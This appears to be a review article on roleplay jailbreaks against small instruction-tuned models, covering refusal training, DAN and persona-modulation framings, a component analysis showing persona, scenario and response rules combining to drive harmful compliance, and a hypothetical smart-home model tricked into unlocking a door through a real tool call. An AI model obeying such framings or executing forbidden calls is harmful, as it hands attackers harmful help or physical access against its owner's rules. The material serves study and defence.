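# Roleplay jailbreaks against small instruction-tuned models, and how refusal training resists them

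## What small instruction-tuned models, refusals and tool calls are

A roleplay jailbreak asks a language model to play a character or continue a story so that it does something it would refuse if asked plainly. Most research on jailbreaks has dealt with large models in data centres. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, found only four models below 5 billion parameters across the established benchmarks they reviewed. Yet people run small models on phones, laptops and household hubs, and many of these models can operate other software. A story in which a butler opens a door is harmless as text, but a model with access to a lock may open a real door while telling it.

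Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and there is no agreed limit on how many a "small" model may have. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes putting small models into a mobile app, sets the limit at about 3 billion. Wang and colleagues set it at 5 billion, and studies of tool calls mostly use models with 3 to 14 billion. The models relevant here are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run them, and instruction-tuned, meaning that they were trained further to answer requests.

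### From text predictor to chat model

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns high probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook The RLHF Book, gives the example of a base model that receives a question about the capital of France and may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

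Supervised fine-tuning trains the predictor to answer requests. Developers collect requests with good answers and continue training with the same next-token objective, but they mask the requests so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. The change comes quickly. In the book's exercise, a base model with 1 billion parameters (OLMo 2) at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it answers concisely and stops.

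Preference optimisation then works on pairs of answers to the same request, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs without first building a separate model of the judges' preferences. Each update of their method, DPO, makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less so, relative to a reference copy of the model from before this stage. For a request x with preferred answer a and rejected answer b, the loss is

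−log σ( β log [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β log [π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the reference copy, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model stays to the reference. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round count for most. Nothing in the formula concerns safety. DPO teaches a model to refuse only if somebody has put in pairs whose better answer is a refusal.

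### The chat template and the system message

A chat template, a short piece of code that comes with the model, turns a chat into the single sequence of tokens that the model receives. It wraps each message in special markers that record its role (system, user or assistant) and ends with the marker that opens an assistant turn, so that the most likely continuation is a reply. The system message comes first. Whoever deploys the model writes it, and the user normally does not see it. It contains standing instructions, such as today's date, the tone to take and what the model may not do.

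The instructions in a system message are text at the start of the same sequence that will contain the user's words. No separate mechanism in the model enforces them, so any authority they have over the user's words comes from training. System messages also routinely assign characters. The example in the RLHF Book has the model answer in the style of a pirate, and Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025), a progress report on a widely used open-source home-automation system, invites users to give their model a personality. Training a model to refuse every character in order to counter roleplay jailbreaks would therefore spoil an ordinary feature.

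### Where refusals come from

Meta's model card for Llama 3.2, which NVIDIA reproduces, describes how Meta trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters to refuse. After pretraining, Meta ran several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Its safety data combined human-written and synthetic examples, including adversarial prompts, which try to get around a refusal, and borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but may be harmless. Meta also tried to limit over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests. It used findings from a red team, a group that deliberately attacks the model, to create more safety data.

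Refusal training of this kind makes refusals a probable answer to certain requests. The model generates a refusal token by token, like any other answer, and has no separate mechanism that blocks requests. How broadly it refuses depends a good deal on which requests the developers thought to include in training. A model is weakly tuned if its training contained little safety data, or data that poorly matches real requests, even if it chats fluently.

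Researchers use the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge deems to have produced the harmful outcome. Wang and colleagues put 70 harmful questions from 14 risk categories to 59 instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, and a classifier marked each reply safe or unsafe. When they asked the questions plainly, 22 of the models had a success rate above 50%. The label "instruction-tuned" is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will refuse, so a roleplay framing's success rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate for the same request without the framing. The rate also depends on the judge's limitations. The classifier in this study assessed replies, and the study did not cover tool use.

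### How text becomes an action

A tool is a function in ordinary software, such as one that reads a thermometer or turns a lock, that can be run in response to a model's output. Each tool has a schema, which describes the function's name, purpose and arguments. The chat template places the schemas of the available tools in the model's context alongside the messages. A model trained in tool use may then answer a request with structured text instead of a sentence. In an example from Hugging Face's developer guide *Tool use*, a user asks for the temperature in Paris, and a model of 8 billion parameters generates the name of a temperature function with the arguments "Paris, France" and "celsius" between a pair of tags. This output alone does not run the function, because a model "cannot actually call the tool itself," according to the guide.

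A parser then extracts the function call from the model's raw output. The one described in Hugging Face's *Response Parsing* uses text patterns to find the function's name and arguments, and stores them in a separate field from the prose. Models format calls differently, so the patterns have to suit the model. The model in the Paris example writes JSON, a common notation for structured data, while Gemma 4 uses its own notation, shown in Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4*. Text that does not fit the pattern stays as text, even if it looks like a call.

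Then the surrounding software runs the function. In Home Assistant's interface for language models, the software validates the arguments against the schema, executes the call and returns the result, or an error, to the model. The model may then request another call or write its final reply. This validation checks the form of the arguments, such as whether a door's name is text, but not whether the person asking is allowed to open the door. Developers can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are meant to help the model choose a tool and do not block anything by themselves.

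A forbidden call is a tool call that the stated policy does not allow, and it can be identified by its name and arguments. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 rules for identifying such calls as small programs. One kind of rule flags a call that leaves a required approval field empty. They also observe that developers train and test refusals overwhelmingly on text. Tool-use training has other aims, which Lambert lists in *Tool Use and Function Calling* as knowing when to make a call, formatting the arguments and using the results. A model can go through both kinds of training without seeing an example in which the right response is to withhold a call.

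Small models also fail at tool calls because of ordinary errors. *Less Is More* describes structured output with stray formatting around it, field names translated into another language, replies that break off halfway, and well-formed output with the wrong values. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model scores 25.7, compared with 67.0 for the 3-billion one and 67.1 for an older 8-billion model, according to the Llama 3.2 card. A small model that makes no forbidden call may therefore have tried and failed to make one, rather than refused. Very small models can make tool calls with narrower training. FunctionGemma, with only 270 million parameters, translates spoken-style requests into phone actions, but Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions* warns that a model of this size needs fine-tuning for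 its particular task.

### Why small models run on phones and in homes

The main attractions of small models are privacy and low cost. A small model runs on hardware that people already own, answers without contacting a server, and keeps what they say to it on the device. Apple builds a 3-billion-parameter model into its devices, and Google's *FunctionGemma* announcement describes a mobile phone game that the 270-million-parameter model runs without a server. Privacy matters most at home, where an assistant hears a great deal. Home Assistant advertises that its AI features can work without any data leaving the house, and *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) presents HomeLLaMA, an on-device assistant with the same purpose.

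Running a model on a phone or similar device also removes some protection. A company that serves a large model from its own data centre can filter inputs and outputs and record who asked for what. Wang and colleagues point out that phones and similar devices lack the computing power for heavy filters, and that misuse of an offline model is far harder to trace. Meta expects developers to add safeguards around Llama 3.2 and recommends lighter ones for constrained devices. One of these is Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, a classifier that labels prompts and replies safe or unsafe. It has about 1 billion parameters, as many as the smaller of the two chat models it would guard. It sorts content into 13 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, so it would probably pass a request to unlock a door, which is innocent or not depending on who makes it.

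Small models can be deployed with safeguards. Apple uses language-specific guardrail models, and in February 2026 it revised the guardrails in its framework for app developers so that they would block harmless content less often. But someone who downloads open weights and connects the model to devices in a house typically gets only the model and has to add guardrails themselves.

### The butler and the front door

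In a hypothetical household, a smart-home hub runs an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, the size of the default model in Home Assistant's Ollama integration, which connects the home software to locally run models. The model has tools for controlling the lights, the heating and the front-door lock. The owner has written in the system message that the assistant may unlock the door for residents but never for guests. A guest then asks the model to play a butler in a story where a visitor is waiting outside for the butler to let them in. This request is a roleplay framing, which is text that supplies a persona, a scenario and often rules for answering in role, and it never explicitly asks the model to open a real door.

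The owner had safer choices. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* explains that the voice assistant cannot reach any device until the user opts in, and its *Exposing entities to Assist* gives locks and garage doors as the reason. Roleplay cannot make the assistant open a lock it has no access to. This owner, however, wants residents to be able to unlock the door by voice, and the software does not check who is speaking, so only a sentence in the system message keeps the guest from unlocking it. Home Assistant also suggests running two assistants on the same small model, one with tools and one only for conversation, because smaller models may not converse reliably when tools are present. That advice is about reliability, but following it would also leave the assistant that plays the butler without a tool to unlock the door.

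The guest's request can end in five ways.

| Outcome | What the model generates | The real door |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A sentence declining to open the door for a guest | Stays locked |
| Harmless participation in the story | A scene in which the butler takes the visitor's name through the letterbox | Stays locked |
| Narrated action | Prose in which the butler turns the key, or a statement that the front door is now unlocked | Stays locked |
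| Imitated call | Text inside the story that looks like an unlock command but does not go through the tool interface | Stays locked |
| Executed forbidden call | A genuine tool call with the name of the lock function and the front door as its argument, which the software runs | Unlocks |

One reply can combine several of these, such as a polite refusal in prose alongside a real unlock call. A narrated action doesn't change the lock, but it can still do harm. A resident who hears that the butler has locked up for the night may go to bed with the door unlocked. But only the last row breaks the owner's rule about guests, so an attack success rate for this house should count only that row. A judge that reads only the prose could count the third row as a success and miss the fifth.

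## How roleplay framings are put together and what each part does

The guest's request to the smart-home model breaks down into the parts that most roleplay framings share. The butler is the persona, the visitor waiting outside is the scenario, and the response rules would be any instructions about how the butler must answer, such as never stepping out of character. People have combined these parts in very different proportions since 2022, and the earliest jailbreaks consisted almost entirely of the persona.

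### From "Do Anything Now" to automated writing

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The best-known family first appears in their data on 8 January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release. It tells the model to become another character, called DAN for "do anything now", and repeats that this character does not have to follow the rules. Other families followed. One claims that the model is in a special developer mode, and another splits it into two characters who always disagree. Others build a fictional world, demand answers in narrative form, or declare the conversation an exception to the usual ethical rules.

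Most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts did so only once. Their prompts averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. When Shen and colleagues mapped all the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to innocent requests for games and stories, so a filter that looks for roleplay would also catch a lot of harmless fiction.

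The most effective prompts drew answers to more than 90% of forbidden questions from each of the six models tested. But Dolly, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, already answered 85.7% of the questions without a jailbreak. On some topics, the framings lowered the success rate. For example, ChatGPT drafted political campaign emails when asked plainly, but under one framing it declined because its character existed for a different purpose.

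*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that fits the character to the request, whereas DAN uses one character for every request. For a question about spreading disinformation, for example, the model is asked to play a propagandist. Across 43 categories of harm, persona modulation raised the share of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.48% in GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% in Claude 2 and from 0.23% to 35.92% in Vicuna, an open model with 33 billion parameters. Vicuna, the smallest of the three, had the lowest rate under the attack. These rates are probably too low, since the classifier that judged the answers missed about a third of the harmful ones in a hand-labelled sample.

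In *DeepInception* the weight moves from the character to the story. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *DeepInception*, asked models for fiction whose characters create further fictions, with the harmful material placed inside the nested scenes. They compare this to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 65% of participants were willing to give apparently dangerous electric shocks on an experimenter's instructions. The analogy is loose, because ordinary training to follow instructions would explain the same behaviour without any authority figure. Their other argument is about probability. Let X be the harmful request, X′ the framing, H′ the story that the model writes first and H the harmful passage. Then

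p(H, H′ | X, X′) = p(H | H′, X, X′) · p(H′ | X, X′)

A passage that is very unlikely right after the bare request may be likely as the next part of a story already under way. The equation holds for any text, so it shows only where a story could have an effect. Experiments are needed to test whether it does. The study's harmfulness scores, which seem to have a floor of 20%, are not attack success rates.

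By 2024 language models were writing the framings too. In *GUARD*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sorted the sentences of 78 collected jailbreaks into eight recurring characteristics and had several cooperating models write new scenarios. They wanted to test whether models follow official guidelines, which became the main theme of a later version, *GUARD* (2025). The 2024 study reports an average success rate of 82% on ChatGPT and three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It counted a reply as a success if its meaning was sufficiently different from a refusal, so a reply could count without containing anything harmful.

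### Four reasons to comply

Researchers have sorted these framings in several ways. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) lists ten patterns under three headings: pretending, shifting the model's attention, and claiming higher privileges. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) separates role play, where the model plays a character, from fictional framing, where the request is part of a story or joke. *SoK* (2026) classifies prompt injections, which are instructions planted in what a model reads. It divides scenario framing into personas and simulations, and describes both as working through "the world or role in which compliance is judged".

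For defending a model, it is more useful to sort framings by the reason they give for doing what the model would otherwise refuse.

| Framing | Reason it supplies | Version for the front door |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted character | The rules do not bind this character | A house computer that ignores its owner's settings |
| Authorised professional | People in this job are allowed to do it | A locksmith whom the owner has called out |
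| Fictional scene | Nobody is really doing it | A butler in a story who lets a visitor in |
| Claimed simulation or test | Nothing here has real effects | A demonstration lock with no door attached |

One prompt can combine several of these reasons. A security exercise, for instance, supplies both a profession and a simulation. A model could recognize some of the reasons as bad more easily than others. A prompt for an unrestricted character openly asks the model to get around its rules, whereas real security staff write to models about attacks and real novelists write about burglars.

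When the model can operate a real lock, the reasons in the last two rows may be false, and the model may be unable to check whether the lock is a demonstration. Similarly, in several of the examples in *SoK*, the character or game leads the model to email out a private document, and the fictional framing does not undo the disclosure.

### Why a role competes with a refusal

The usual explanation for why roleplay jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two ways safety training can fail. The first, which they call competing objectives, happens when a prompt brings a model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to decline harmful requests. In preference training, for example, one pair of answers may reward staying in character while another rewards refusing. A roleplay jailbreak calls for both at once, and the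 training may not have settled which the model should do.

Response rules can intensify the conflict. An instruction about the form of an answer is usually harmless in itself, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. But some instructions about form rule out a refusal, so a model that follows them has already partly complied before it addresses the harmful part of the request.

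The second failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may understand a framing even though its refusal training contained nothing like it. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which of the two failures is responsible. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists claims of a research or educational purpose under competing objectives, but such a claim could also work because few examples in the safety data included one.

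If competing objectives are the right explanation, a role should not be strictly necessary, and anything that makes a helpful answer seem more fitting should have some effect. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested this by rewriting harmful requests in eleven tones, such as fearful, curious or polite, without adding a character or story. They gave the requests to 16 models. On the HarmBench set of harmful requests, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 7.0% to 64.5% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and from 0.5% to 25.5% for the 1-billion-parameter version.

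Those increases look larger than they are. Averaged over all the models, single styles drew unsafe answers to between 2.3% and 13.8% of HarmBench requests, compared with about 10% for neutral wording. The large figures for individual models therefore seem to count a request as answered if any of the eleven styles worked, while neutral wording got only one attempt. Fearful, curious and compassionate phrasing were still somewhat above the neutral average. Tone therefore probably matters a little, and a study that attributes an effect to the role should check whether the framing's tone caused part of it.

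### Taking the framing apart

The studies that introduced these framings mostly compared a whole framing with none, so they could not show which part makes a framing effective. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, separated the parts and traced their effects inside the models. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Qwen3 (14 billion). The harmful requests came from two public collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. The four framings were an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise and a historical case study, and all cast the model as an authorised professional.

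The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of requests asked plainly, depending on the model and the benchmark, but only between 0% and 10.4% on average across the four framings. Qwen3's refusal rate fell the most, from 99.4% of AdvBench requests to zero under every framing. Letting it reason step by step before answering only slightly reduced how often it gave harmful help with framed AdvBench requests, from 97.4% to 91.6%. The historical case study was generally the weakest framing, and Llama still refused 21.0% of HarmBench requests under it.

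The roleplay framing may not account for the whole drop in refusals. Llama and the two Qwen models received plain requests along with a short system message telling them to be a helpful assistant. The framed requests came without that message, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the framing from the effect of removing the message. Gemma had no system message in either condition because its chat template does not accept one. Its refusals still fell from 52.7% to 4.2% on AdvBench and from 41.0% to 5.9% on HarmBench, so a large drop does not depend on removing the message.

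Gemma's starting figures are doubtful because they come from a keyword screen that could count a long reply as an answer even if it contained a refusal. A later run used a language model to judge replies to about half of the same AdvBench requests, and Gemma refused 98.8% of them when asked plainly. The low end of the 41.0–99.4% range is probably due as much to the screen as to the model.

The study's second experiment removes the problem with the system message. Persona, scenario and response rules can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. (The response rules here include the task that the model must carry out in its role.) Chowdhury and colleagues ran all eight on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests, and kept the request, the chat template and the handling of system messages the same throughout. Whatever changes between two combinations must then come from the added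 text. The judge sorted replies into refusals, harmful compliance, meaning concrete help towards a harmful goal, and everything else, such as safe discussion or an irrelevant answer. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
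| Response rules | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and response rules | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and response rules | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

The parts of a roleplay framing raise harmful compliance far more in combination than alone. The persona by itself adds 3.7 percentage points, the scenario 5.4 and the response rules 12.5. With Qwen3 included, so that the averages cover all four models, adding the scenario to the response rules raises harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the response rules to the scenario raises it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raises it by another 12.4.

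An interaction is the difference between a part's effect alone and its effect when another part is present. In the table, the scenario adds 5.4 points to a plain request but 39.4 points to a request that already has response rules, so the interaction is 34.0 points (35.0 for all four models). When a persona is present, the interaction in the four-model data is slightly negative, at −9.2. This may reflect limited room for a further rise rather than interference between the parts, since the persona with either of the other parts already raises harmful compliance to about 50%.

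How much a persona raises harmful compliance depends on which other parts of the framing are already present. In the three-model data, the increase is 31.2 points when the persona is added to the scenario alone and 24.5 when it is added to the response rules alone. The increase of only 12.4 points when it is added last therefore doesn't mean the persona is unimportant.

The table also shows why refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. Persona with scenario and scenario with response rules have almost the same refusal rate, 23.6% and 23.7%, but harmful compliance is 50.5% for the first and 65.8% for the second.

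The reliability of the individual figures depends on the judge, which marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies as uncertain, including 8,001 that it had counted as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how the effects would change if every uncertain or "other" label were wrong in the least favourable direction. The scenario's 38.4-point increase could shrink to 9.9 points and the response rules' 53.7-point increase to 17.9, while the persona's 12.4-point increase could become anything from −26.5 to +46.3. Errors this one-sided are very unlikely, but no independent human check of the labels narrows these bounds. There is therefore strong evidence that the scenario and the response rules each have a positive effect when the other is present, but the persona's effect when added last is less certain.

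Some of the effect credited to the response rules may come from the content they require, not just from the pressure to answer in role. In one set of runs, Llama received the harmless counterparts of AdvBench requests inside the red-team framing, with the scenario and response rules but no persona. The judge found harmful help in 31.4% of the replies and useful help in only 14.3%, and more than half of the replies were repetitive, incoherent or off topic. This framing can therefore produce harmful material even when the request is harmless.

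These results are about authorised professionals and may not carry over to a character like DAN. DAN's description consists entirely of rules about how it answers, so its persona can hardly be separated from its response rules.

### What a persona can do without a story

The personas in the component study had little effect alone, but the study tested only four fixed professional roles. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the personas that lower refusals most. They started with descriptions of characters from novels and films, with names and background removed. None of the descriptions referred to a harmful request. They selected one persona for its effect on GPT-4o-mini and another for its effect on GPT-4o, and placed each in the system message. They then tried the GPT-4o-mini persona on two smaller open models. The figures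 are for AdvBench.

| Model | Refusals without persona | Refusals with persona | Harmful answers without persona | Harmful answers with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.7% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 99.6% | 24.6% | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 99.6% | 87.5% | 4.6% | 5.6% |

The study's summary gives a 50–70% drop in refusal rates, but the size of the drop clearly depends on the model. Refusals almost disappeared in the two models for which Zhang and colleagues had selected the personas, and fell only slightly in Llama 3.1. The rate of harmful answers, however, changed little. GPT-4o-mini almost stopped refusing but gave harmful answers about as rarely as before, because it deflected the requests without explicitly refusing. On TrustLLM, a benchmark whose prompts are already jailbreaks,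 the persona had a somewhat larger effect, raising the rate of harmful answers from 22.5% to 28.8% in GPT-4o-mini and from 24.0% to 36.4% in Llama 3.1. This fits the component study, in which a persona mattered mainly in combination with other parts of the prompt.

The persona's position also mattered. The most effective of the study's 35 starting personas lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on AdvBench to 47.5% in the system message, to 62.7% at the start of the user's message, and only to 84.8% at the end of it. None of the 35 lowered GPT-4o's refusal rate below 93.7% in any position. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models respond most to personas placed where they usually appear in training data. In the household, the owner writes the system message, so the guest can only use the weaker positions in the user's message. Someone who downloads the model and runs it alone can write both messages.

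Zhang and colleagues then tested three defences that change only the prompt. The first adds a line to the system message telling the model that it knows right from wrong and will not easily adopt a bad persona. This raised the refusal rate on AdvBench from 0.8% to 48.5% in GPT-4o, but only from 1.3% to 5.0% in GPT-4o-mini. Having another model paraphrase the persona raised the rates to 26.7% and 30.2% respectively, and a prompt that puts safety ahead of other goals raised them to 16.2% and 18.5%. All these rates are far below the 98–99% the models reached with no persona. The comparison measured only refusals, which had turned out to be a poor guide to harmful answers, and it did not include the smaller open models. GPT-4o's result therefore gives little reason to expect a similar gain from adding such a line to a 4-billion-parameter model's instructions.

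## Which small models give way to roleplay, and why

Small models respond very differently to the same roleplay framing, even when they are the same size and refuse plain requests about equally often. Two large surveys allow a comparison, although neither was designed specifically to study roleplay. In their results, a low attack success rate can mean either that a model refuses or that it cannot follow the story well enough to give harmful help.

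### Plain requests and nested fiction

In *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They gave each model plain harmful requests from five public collections, then tried five kinds of jailbreak, including the nested fiction of Li and colleagues. The models received no system message and always generated the most probable next token, so repeating a request should give the same reply. Yi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, to judge the replies because simpler rule-based matching had counted off-topic replies as successful attacks.

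| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers under nested fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 52% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 1.4% | 22% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 1.4% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.0% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.7% | 20% |
| MiniCPM-2B | 7.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.9% | 28% |
| MiniCPM3-4B | 14.1% | 62% |
| MiniCPM-1B | 14.5% | 64% |
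| MobiLlama-1B | 21.0% | 4% |
| MobileLLaMA-1.4B | 30.8% | 38% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 63.8% | 40% |

A developer who tested only plain requests would have picked Qwen2.5-3B as the safest of the 13. Under nested fiction it was the worst.

The two columns use different questions. The first averages five collections, while the nested-fiction rates are all multiples of two percentage points, which suggests a single set of about 50 requests. The increases for Qwen2.5-3B and MiniCPM3-4B are too large for this difference to explain. Qwen2.5-3B answered at most 2.1% of the requests in any of the five collections, and MiniCPM3-4B answered at most 20.0%, compared with 62% under nested fiction. But Llama-3.2-1B's increase from 2% to 10% could easily be chance, because 10% is only about five harmful answers out of 50 and the model had already reached 5.4% on one of the plain collections.

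Nested fiction seems to make two of the worst models safer. TinyLlama answered more than half of the requests in every plain collection but only 40% under nested fiction, and MobiLlama's answer rate fell from 21.0% to 4%.

### Human-written templates across 59 models

A larger survey by Wang and colleagues, which appeared at the CCS security conference in November 2026, found the same thing. They asked each model 70 questions plainly, then placed each question in five templates drawn at random from 114 that people had written and shared online, for 350 templated attempts per model. To judge the responses, they used a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark that had agreed with human judgments about 93% of the time in earlier tests.

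The survey does not include a count of how many of the 114 templates use roleplay, but there is indirect evidence that many do. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) lists "role play" and "fictional character" among the most common themes in jailbreaks written by real users, and the collection by Shen and colleagues contains many invented characters. Coded language and plain denials of ethical limits are also common, so the template results cover a mix of tactics in which roleplay is prominent.

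| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers with templates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.9% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.4% | 7.4% |
| MiniCPM3-4B | 15.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 26.6% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 14.3% | 3.4% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B (chat version) | 75.7% | 59.1% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B (version 1.0) | 71.4% | 59.7% |
| MobiLlama-1B | 64.3% | 9.1% |

Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B have about the same number of parameters and answered plain requests about equally often. Adding templates almost doubled Gemma's answer rate and cut Llama's by two thirds, a difference that neither the models' size nor their answer rates on plain requests would have predicted.

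### Resistance that comes from confusion

MobiLlama-1B gave harmful answers to 64.3% of plain requests, so a roleplay template had few refusals to overcome. A drop to 9.1% with a template probably means that the template confused the model.

Wang and colleagues checked this by having another model rate each reply's relevance to the harmful request from 1 to 3. The families that seemed most resistant to complex jailbreaks had the lowest scores, and their scores fell the most from plain to jailbroken requests. Refusals, which might also score low, are unlikely to explain much of this, because these families seldom refused even openly harmful requests.

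Yi and colleagues found the same thing by reading replies. TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA and MobiLlama often answered jailbreaks with meaningless phrases unrelated to the prompt, and the judge marked these as harmless. Those jailbreaks hid words in ASCII art or used less common languages, both of which are hard for a small model to read. Nested fiction is in ordinary English, so applying this explanation to MobiLlama's 4% is an inference, though a reasonable one.

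A roleplay framing can mislead a model only if the model can keep track of a character, a situation and some rules, often over several hundred tokens, and still answer the request. A model that loses track gives no harmful help, for reasons unrelated to safety. This would explain why, of the 22 models in the larger survey that answered more than half of the plain requests, all but a few gave harmful answers less often with templates. Templates raised the rate in all five MiniCPM models, most of which refused plain requests fairly well. Part of the contrast is arithmetic, since the rate for a model that already answers 70% of requests can fall by up to 70 percentage points but rise by only 30.

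Confusion also affects the quality of the harmful answers that get through. In the weaker families, successful jailbreaks often produced the same generic phrase over and over. About 80% of the three-word sequences in the output of Dolly, an early open model with 2.8 billion parameters, were repeats. The figure was under 5% for the two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters that Wang and colleagues tested for comparison. Useless repetition still counts toward the success rate as much as a detailed set of instructions does.

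Some low rates seem to reflect real resistance. Phi-4-mini scores 67.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 68.6 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. It should be able to follow a template, but it gave harmful answers to only 3.4% of templated requests.

Llama-3.2-1B's 7.4% result is harder to explain because it could come from incapacity, from training or from both. The model scores 59.5 on IFEval against 80.2 for Gemma-3-1B, so Gemma may be better at following the template's instructions, although Llama leads on MMLU, with 49.3 against 38.8. Some of the adversarial prompts in Meta's safety data may also have resembled templates that had been public for over a year.

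### The same model under different templates

A third study shows that Llama-3.2-1B is capable enough to follow a framing. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) put 400 harmful requests to each of 12 models, first plainly and then inside jailbreaks from two published collections, one of them by Shen and colleagues. Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful answers to 16.0% of the plain requests and 65.6% of those inside jailbreaks. Four small models appear in all three studies.

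| Model | Yi and colleagues: plain, then nested fiction | Wang and colleagues: plain, then templates | Pal: plain, then templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.0% → 10% | 21.4% → 7.4% | 16.0% → 65.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.7% → 20% | 27.1% → 16.9% | 10.6% → 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.9% → 28% | 12.9% → 14.9% | 11.8% → 70.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 1.4% → 30% | 20.0% → 28.0% | 4.8% → 25.4% |

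Phi-3.5-mini's rate stays between 25% and 30% under all three sets of framings, while Llama-3.2-1B's ranges from 7.4% to 65.6%. The studies used different framings, questions, judges, and methods of generating replies. Pal ran the small models in a compressed format and sampled tokens partly at random for the Llama and Qwen models, whereas both surveys always took the most probable token. The questions probably account for much of the difference in the plain rates. Wang and colleagues included categories such as government decisions and political lobbying, which many developers may never have trained their models to refuse.

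Pal also found that 24.7% of Llama-3.2-1B's replies to wrapped requests were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer. Even if the judge had wrongly counted all of them as harmful, 40.9% of the replies would still be harmful. The model can therefore follow at least some jailbreaks well enough to give harmful help, and its low rate in the larger survey depends as much on that survey's templates as on the model.

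In Pal's study, the templates had a similar effect on every model when measured by the odds of a harmful answer (the number of harmful answers for each harmless one). They multiplied those odds by between 5.7 and 18.1, from the smallest model to the largest. On that evidence, a model that gives harmful answers to 10% of plain requests could give them to about 39% to 67% of requests that use a template. The larger survey contradicts this pattern, since its templates often lowered the rate of harmful answers.

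Which framings work on a model also depends partly on chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started from 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models trained on each dataset differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. Every base model was given the same safety training twice, with the examples shuffled differently each time. The most effective of 91 human-written jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

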